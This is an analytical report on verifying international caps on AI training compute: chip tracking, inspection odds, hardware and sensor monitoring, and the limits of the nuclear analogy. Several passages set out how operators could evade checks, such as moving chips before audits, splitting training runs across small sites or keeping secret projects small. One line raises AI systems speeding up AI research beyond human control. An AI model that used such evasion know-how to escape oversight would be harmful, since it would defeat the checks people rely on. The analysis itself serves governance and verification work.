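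The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster recalled Nvidia's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but he had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In mid-November Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

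The version that a House committee passed in March would also accept "periodic" audits in place of location signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an operator could move chips before an expected visit, and argues that audits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the IAEA's experience supports the point.

The act would be of limited use for checking a training cap because it would show where a chip was but not what it had computed. It also covers only chips that go abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about data centres in the United States.

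### Twenty visits to a hundred sites

Once companies have declared their sites, inspectors can choose some at random. Suppose there are 100 declared sites, five are breaking the cap, and inspectors visit 20. They miss all five only if every one is among the 80 sites they don't visit. The chance of visiting at least one violator is therefore

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.68

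A 68 percent chance of being caught may be enough to deter a company or government. But that figure holds only if inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit a violator. The table shows how the chance varies with this and other assumptions.

| Situation | Chance of catching a violator |
|---|---|
| 20 visits, five violators | 68% |
| 45 visits, five violators | 95% |
| 20 visits, five violators, but inspectors recognise only half of violations | 41% |
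| 20 visits, one violator | 20% |
| 20 visits spread over a year, five violators that train for the same three months and leave no trace | 23% |
| Any number of visits to declared sites, with the violation at an undeclared one | 0% |

The chance of detection falls to 23 percent because only about five of the year's 20 visits would take place during the three months of training. This is why Shavit's stored records matter. If the chips or the developer kept reliable records, visits after the run could also expose it, and the chance of detection would return towards 68 percent, though by then the company would have its model.

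Random visits to declared sites will not find an undeclared one. For that, inspectors need a reason to look elsewhere, such as missing chips, a satellite picture or a tip from an employee, and the right to demand a visit.

Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, and may fail below that. That many chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, so a hidden site near the limit of satellite detection could break the cap between two quarterly inspections. Electricity records may help, although other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, also uses a lot of power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training.

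Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites are the hardest part of the problem, and that the eight proposals they compared focus more on declared sites. A government that means to cheat will choose the least closely watched route, so its chance of being caught depends mostly on the weakest check. Good tracking of new chips would at least stop the hidden stock from growing, and the search could then concentrate on chips that existed when the agreement began.

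### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues intend their six layers to cover both declared and undeclared activity. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Satellites are only a supplement, because they could miss a well-hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues describe how ready each layer is, but do not estimate how many years it would take to prepare.

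| Layer | What it observes | What it may miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and models that a chip uses | Work on chips whose security someone has broken | Limited versions exist; reliable ones may need new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Encrypted data, and work that stays behind the tap | The analysis is unsolved; the best taps need redesigned hardware |
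| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use, heat and similar signals, compared with repeated parts of declared runs | Runs small enough to fall within the margin of error | Sensors are fairly simple; much of the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees report | Projects run by a small, loyal group | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Well-prepared lies | Could start with little preparation |
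| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepted messages and computer intrusions reveal | Well-guarded projects | Already in use, but outsiders cannot easily check the evidence |

Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the clearest view. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could make the chip keep a signed record of every model it trained and the data it used. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets a program analyse secret data and release only the agreed result. Several chip companies already offer versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Anthropic took part willingly, so the trial does not show whether the method would work against a government trying to deceive inspectors.

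Such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in products of this kind made by Intel and AMD. An inspector may also distrust the company that designed the chip, especially if the company is in the country being inspected. Many flaws cannot be repaired once the hardware is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

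A chip could also count its own operations, which would be the most direct check on a cap. H100s already have counters that do something similar, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype of a secure counter. The same review includes an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

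Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties, because both sides can inspect them and fit them to existing chips. But a network tap between servers might have to handle 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to either keep only samples or analyse the data as they passed. Nobody yet has a complete method for confirming from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checks. The design is schematic and does not address undeclared computers.

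Sensors have been tested more. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, in tests on ten types of model in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested whether the software would work if an operator disguised a training run.

People who work on a secret project may report violations that instruments miss. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would report it. With 20 people, that chance falls to 18 percent. A government could keep a secret project small, and automation of AI research will make that easier.

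Baker and colleagues also consider how to protect informants. A company would regularly send its relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control, and every visit would last the same amount of time, so managers could not tell who had reported something. In a police state, an employee might still be too afraid to speak.

The six layers are probably less independent than they appear. If each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, together they would catch 98 percent of violations. But a small, carefully chosen team could defeat all three layers that rely on human sources: whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies. If those three count as one layer, the figure falls to 94 percent. The other three layers are technical and not ready. Without them, the figure would be 50 percent.

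### From evidence to a verdict

Most findings will be ambiguous at first. A site may have unexplained chip-hours because its operator trained a forbidden model, used slow software, or kept poor records. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then examine the site more closely, and then request access to information they would not normally see. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off the cluster during the investigation.

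Inspectors can easily confirm that a cluster is off, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the reliable last resort. But a shutdown would also stop any commercial or public services running on the cluster, so governments would be reluctant to demand one on weak evidence. They would also have to decide who does the checking. The host country might trust an international agency more than a rival's inspectors, but the agency would have no spies of its own.

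Even a clear inspection result would show only how large the training run was. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, and that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. A compute cap partly avoids this difficulty because chips and electricity can be measured, but inspectors still could not determine whether a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is safe.

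### What it would cost and how long it would take

Baker, who also led the work on the six layers, estimated in 2023 that inspections of large-scale AI training would cost roughly the same as nuclear safeguards inspections or less. The estimate includes the cost of the inspections and of interruptions to data centres. It assumes that the rules apply only to large-scale training in data centres and that nobody can use ordinary chips to get round them. It leaves out the cost of developing and manufacturing secure hardware, which could be far larger. The $120 billion for replacing insecure chips would pay for about 800 years of IAEA verification at the 2022 rate of about $150 million a year.

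Baker was cautiously optimistic about AI agreements in general. He concluded that the main foreseeable difficulties of checking them could be reduced to ones governments had managed in nuclear arms control. For example, governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

This optimism depended on researchers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they could quickly extend. An early start mattered because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. Baker also thought governments would tolerate less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, as long as they gave AI risks a lower priority.

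His nuclear comparison still works well for inspections, but less well for the technology. In 2023 he focused on mechanisms built into chips. Two years later, he and his colleagues judged that these mechanisms would probably have unfixable flaws unless governments made a major effort, and they gave a larger role to separate devices and human sources.

Others disagree about how soon checking could begin. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked beside a company's staff, questioned them and examined its equipment could make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved run. Such inspections could start quickly, but only where a government was willing to let inspectors from a rival or an agency so close to its most valuable secrets. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025)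 finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions about politics and technology, governments could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. The Initiative doubts that companies on their own would reach the standard of secrecy that states demand in arms control.

In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This would begin the second of Baker's preparations, and neither government would have to accept a cap first.

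The longer a pause in AI development lasts, the more chips a country can add, and the faster it can catch up with the frozen frontier if it decides to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem. In one numerical example, two rivals can sustain a pause for about 19 months, or about 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved, though these figures depend on the assumptions chosen. Secure counters inside chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so a pause that began soon would have to rely on inspectors, simpler devices and informants.

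## Where the comparison fails: AI inputs spread, improve and have ordinary uses

Most proposed checks on AI track chips, much as IAEA inspectors track uranium and plutonium. Klyman and Piliero accept that both technologies depend on a physical input that few actors have enough of, but they add that "this is where the important similarities end". Horowitz and Kahn (2025) dispute even that similarity in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They describe the nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and they think AI has no such input.

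### Chips compared with uranium

Companies buy AI chips by the million for ordinary business, whereas few people outside the nuclear industry have any use for uranium or plutonium. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, want governments to control computing hardware but concede that chips, which are not radioactive, are harder to detect than nuclear material.

The amount of computing power to track is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. Even at the slower pace, the chips sold in one quarter three years from now would supply 16 times as much computing power as those sold in a quarter today.

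The usual reply is that very few companies can make advanced chips. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge this, but they expect Chinese companies to catch up in time because they have strong commercial reasons to try. Export controls add to those reasons by making substitutes more valuable, and smugglers evade the controls anyway. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the controls can delay a competitor but not keep it out.

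The delay still looked substantial in late 2026. In November Epoch AI compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI found that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. This suggests that chip production was still holding China back, although the comparison covers only one site in each country and leaves out any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it does not measure the overall gap.

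Horowitz and Kahn also make uranium sound easier to control than it was. In 1945, the Franck Report had already dismissed the idea of buying up the world's supply. Enriching uranium was harder than obtaining it, so a chip factory is better compared with an enrichment plant than with a uranium mine. On that comparison, chips look easier to control. Iran built enrichment plants in secret, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. The main obstacle is commercial demand. Governments could restrict enrichment without upsetting many businesses, but almost every large company now wants what the chips provide.

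### Where peaceful use ends

Klyman and Piliero see a sharp distinction between peaceful and military nuclear work. A country can run power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which they receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI has no such separation, because the same model that helps chemists find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

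Limits on AI would also affect many more people. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry.

The nuclear line is less firm than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but Japan built the Rokkasho plant to recover plutonium for reactor fuel. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, objects to the idea of a natural boundary. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments settled it, when they did, through political, legal and technical bargaining. The 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium is an example, since nothing in the physics changes abruptly at that level.

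A compute threshold would be another negotiated line, and Röhrlich's argument answers the objection that AI has no ready-made one. But it would separate harmless from dangerous work much less well than a limit on uranium enrichment does. Inspectors who find uranium enriched to 90 percent learn something about its owner's intentions, because it has few uses apart from weapons and some specialised reactors. They would learn little about intentions from a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which mainly shows that its owner could afford it.

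### A fixed threshold covers less each year

A kilogram of uranium-235 holds as much energy now as it did in 1945. Bomb designers did learn to manage with less of it, but physics limits how far they can go. With AI, developers keep finding better training methods and preparing better data, so each FLOP produces more. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a result that takes *C* FLOP today will take

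*C* ÷ *g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years

If efficiency triples every year, developers can match a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, one-ninth as much. A law that applies only above 10^26 FLOP would not cover the newer model.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three published estimates close to tripling. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about threefold from the falling price of using open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold.

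An experiment with small models gives a lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. They used up to 10^19 FLOP and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9 times a year. The largest run used a ten-millionth of the compute of a frontier run, so the rate may not hold at that scale. But if data matter this much at larger scales too, a ban on research into new algorithms would miss most of the improvement unless it also covered work on data.

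MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, but it uses a slightly different measure, the least training compute that any model has needed to match a score other models have already reached. By this measure, the compute required falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The range is rough because the method relies on best-fit lines and on weights chosen by judgement. Still, catching up is plausibly faster than leading, because a latecomer can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models.

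The table applies each rate to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The last column shows when 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, would be enough to match it.

| Estimate | Gain per year | FLOP needed after two years | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with small models | 1.9 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 7.3 |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 |
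| Price of open models | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 |
| Catching up, low estimate | 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| Catching up, high estimate | 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 |

Which rate matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Governments should worry about the catch-up rate if they want to keep more countries and groups from matching today's best models, much as the NPT limited the spread of the bomb. If they want to stop everyone from going further, they can pay more attention to the slower rates. All these rates come from years of open research, and a treaty that restricted research would presumably lower them.

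Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that the algorithms developers discovered between 2012 and 2023 saved proportionately more compute in larger training runs. If that pattern continues, a cap on the size of runs also denies developers part of the benefit of new algorithms, which is a good reply to critics of compute limits. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds moderate evidence that limits on algorithms would not work without limits on compute.

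Governments could also lower the threshold, but to keep up with a threefold annual gain they would have to cut it by two thirds every year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 10^23 in a little over six years, and inspectors would then have to deal with far more developers, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

### Measuring the model instead

A limit could apply to the trained model rather than to the compute that went into it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure for this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to make such predictions. The loss is usually the average of

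−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

so a lower number is better, and perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity. Companies would agree on a series of limits, based on loss and other measurements. None would pass a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit in the way they weaken a compute threshold, at least for pretraining, because they lower the loss as well.

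Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. By the formula above, the first rate means that each year's models gave the correct next token about 2 percent more probability than the previous year's. The second rate is equivalent to an increase of about 17 percent a year.

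Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so the acceleration does not show how quickly a compute threshold is losing its effect. The acceleration may also be a one-off. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. That would explain much of the jump but probably not all, because over those two slow years and the nine months after February combined, loss still fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, more than twice the earlier rate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

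More seriously, a limit based on loss leaves out everything after pretraining. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for good answers to problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A 2023 agreement not to go much below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to the end of 2025.

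Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. A loss limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to develop better training methods. A threshold on total training compute would at least count the reinforcement learning.

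Neither kind of limit counts inference, the compute used to run a model. A model often does better with the same weights if it can reason for longer or try a problem repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability sped up at around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Developers were also using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in those months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The fourth measure, a coding test that gave models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not been training models for those conditions.

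A government could therefore keep to a training cap and still get more out of its existing models by running them for longer or running more copies. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict this, since running models also takes chips. But it would also restrict ordinary uses of AI, which a cap on large training runs would mostly leave alone.

### Training across many sites

Developers have preferred to train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters, stored in two bytes each. Sending all of them to another site over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, the chips will be idle more than 90 percent of the time. If the sites exchange results only every 500 steps, the delay adds about 3 percent to the training time.

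The difficulty is keeping the copies at different sites from drifting apart between exchanges. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that let eight separate groups of processors train small language models while communicating 500 times less than usual. Those models were far smaller than frontier ones, so the result shows that the approach can work but not what it would cost at full scale.

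A company or government could hide a training run by splitting it across several sites. Satellites can usually find 10,000 H100 chips in one place, but would probably miss ten sites with 1,000 chips each. Together, those sites could still exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP if split training worked well at that scale.

But spreading out a training run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. The operator still has to obtain 10,000 chips without leaving a gap in the sales records, and also needs more buildings and staff, and fast connections between the sites. Under MIRI's treaty, each of the ten sites would be far too large to leave undeclared. Distributed training therefore weakens searches for large buildings much more than it weakens chip tracking.

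### Copies that nobody can recall

Everyone who wants a bomb has to find fissile material, but a model needs to be trained only once and can then be copied. The weights in the example above take up two terabytes and fit on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across borders, which intelligence agencies can notice fairly easily.

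Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others can then run the models on their own computers, and the developers can't take them back. A little further training can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download. The best open models still trail the leading closed ones by only months. Horowitz and Kahn think this undermines the case for controlling the frontier. If open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, a limit on a few leading companies will not prevent much.

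Someone who downloads a large model but has few chips can run only a few copies, so controlling hardware may prevent large-scale use, but it will not stop one person from asking the model for help with a poison. Sastry and colleagues accept that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

The timing of any check therefore matters more. After inspectors caught North Korea in 1992, other governments had years to negotiate over its plutonium. Once someone has published a model's weights, governments have no stock to negotiate over. A rule about dangerous models would have to take effect before release, and a rule to prevent theft before training ends.

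### Companies, open-ended gains and no Hiroshima

Governments built the first atomic bombs and controlled the technology for years afterwards, whereas companies lead in AI. Companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero, who expect companies to look for loopholes in any restriction. A company can also move its data centres abroad, which a national weapons laboratory would be very unlikely to do.

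This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. IAEA inspectors already work in privately owned plants, and chemical companies accept inspections under the ban on chemical weapons. Klyman and Piliero themselves suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion, nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building an international system. A government that cannot regulate its own developers can't promise a rival that they will comply. But if an international agreement has to wait for domestic rules, each government may hesitate to restrict its own companies while the other side's remain free.

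Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in what a country gains by having more. Horowitz and Kahn call the value of the bomb binary, because even one old weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. Beyond a certain number, more weapons add little. The value of AI rises more smoothly with performance, and Klyman and Piliero list the lack of such a plateau among the main differences. A superpower could accept a cap on missiles because it already had enough to destroy its rival, but it is hard to say how much AI would be enough.

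The United States and the Soviet Union kept building bombs long after they could destroy each other, as if additional bombs still had value. Smooth gains also make arms control easier, because if a slightly larger training run brings only a slightly better model, a small violation does little harm and governments can accept weaker checks. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

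Klyman and Piliero also point out that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. They see nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and several works in Hatz's review likewise contrast the shock of 1945 with today's disagreement about the risks of AI. Röhrlich finds this story too simple. Some people who shaped postwar nuclear policy thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and governments took more than a decade to create the IAEA. When Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he also wanted to draw attention away from the military uses of nuclear energy and to strengthen American leadership.

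The history of the test ban supports Röhrlich. Hiroshima did not produce a treaty. Fallout killed far fewer people at the time, but it helped produce one because it gave the public a specific complaint. A smaller AI disaster might likewise help produce a specific limit, but the harm from AI might never come as a single event. CISAC's article compares the threat from AI to nuclear winter rather than to a nuclear attack.

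### What a flawed comparison is good for

The critics do not agree on what should replace the nuclear model. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. These bodies are sensible examples for product safety, but they offer less help with a rival government that trains an AI model in secret. Airlines and drug companies have a reason to cooperate because they want access to markets, and such a government may not have that incentive.

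Klyman and Piliero would limit behaviour instead of technology. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither country could stop the other from acquiring the means to do so. The American and Soviet navies agreed to follow rules when their ships came close to each other and to give advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notice of large training runs, and Daley later proposed something close to this. Although they criticise the nuclear comparison, they take one of their main ideas from a Cold War arms control agreement about ships.

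Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that the works in the review often use it for concepts, precedents and warnings, which do not require the technologies to be closely alike. Most critics instead attack it as a source of policies to copy. Theories of deterrence, for example, give researchers terms to describe rivalry over AI, including how it differs from nuclear rivalry. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got key ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its security, and warned that AI developers therefore should not count on a secret lead to give them time for safety work.

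This defence is sound but modest. It justifies studying nuclear history, which few of the critics oppose, but leaves open whether an IAEA for AI would work. Even using that history as a warning requires some likeness between the two cases, since a failure in 1946 is relevant to AI only if similar causes are at work.

The best support for Hatz comes from cases where studying the history closely improves a proposal. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to share AI safety technology, as the Americans shared the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Jeffrey Ding, another author in Hatz's review, studied when such sharing succeeded and failed. He found that sharing complex safety technologies requires close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Inspectors face the same difficulty. Panda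 and McKeon, who are otherwise wary of the analogy, single out verification as an area where the nuclear experience can still help.

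## What apocalyptic rhetoric about AI has led to

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. They called reducing the risk a "global priority" but did not say who should do what. This omission probably made the statement easier to sign, since people who wanted a worldwide ban and people who wanted more safety research could both agree with it.

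Two months earlier, Elon Musk and others had called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, but no leading company stopped.

More drastic requests came in the autumn of 2025. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. In October the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 letter, organised the Superintelligence Statement. Its signers wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

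In 2026 more of the warnings came from inside the companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January of a "real danger" of damage to civilisation. In July 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), about the risk that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and speed it up beyond human control. In September Amodei asked the industry to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had already objected.

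| Date | Who gave the warning | What they asked for | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk and others | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | How anyone would check |
| May 2023 | Researchers and company heads | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Every measure |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | A worldwide halt to work on superintelligence | Treaty details, which MIRI drafted that November |
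| October 2025 | Signers of the Superintelligence Statement | A ban until superintelligence is safe and has public support | Who would judge this, and how to enforce the ban |
| July 2026 | 1,386 company employees | US support for an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research | When to use the tools |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Laws on testing, outside evaluators and the speed of AI research | How to bind other countries |

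The company employees and Amodei asked for less than Yudkowsky and Soares did, but they asked for things that someone could start on immediately. A ban on superintelligence needs an agreement between governments, while Amodei began part of his own plan the day he published it.

### The same stakes as a reason to race

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) traces how the phrase then spread. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The White House has also linked the wartime programme to its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research.

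People who call for a new Manhattan Project mostly fear that China will build advanced AI first, not that AI will kill everyone. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and he rejected a slowdown because it might help China. The comparison with the bomb suits both people who want a treaty and people who want to win the race, much like Krepon's two camps in the Cold War.

Some people want both to slow AI development and to stay ahead of rival states. Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI research and wrote in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. If China refused, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The Franck Report of 1945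 similarly proposed protecting the American lead if a ban seemed unlikely.

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds one useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic likewise make decisions alone that could harm millions of people. In their case, the harm would come later, when others misused a model they had released. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve a nuclear first strike. Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with the dangers of AI, and a race would reduce that time.

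The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people use historical comparisons because they have comforting endings. The superpowers managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War, so comparing AI with that race implies that AI will also turn out well. In Caixin's *No, the AI race is not today's "Manhattan Project"* (2026), Tooze adds that the comparison offers both urgency and reassurance, and that AI came out of private companies built on search engines and advertising.

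The Manhattan Project gives another reason for caution, because it outlasted the fear that started it. It began as a race against Germany and continued even after American investigators had learned, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Today's fear has a better basis, because China is a much more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons.

### What a warning does to the people who read it

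Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI catastrophes, others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none.

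The catastrophe headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence that they distracted people from present harms was inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

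This is good evidence about individual readers, at least just after they have seen a few headlines, but weaker evidence about newspapers, ministries and research funders, which have limited space, staff and money and may have to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

A warning can also change someone's beliefs without moving them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction ranked last of the six themes overall, but fourth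 among 18- to 24-year-olds.

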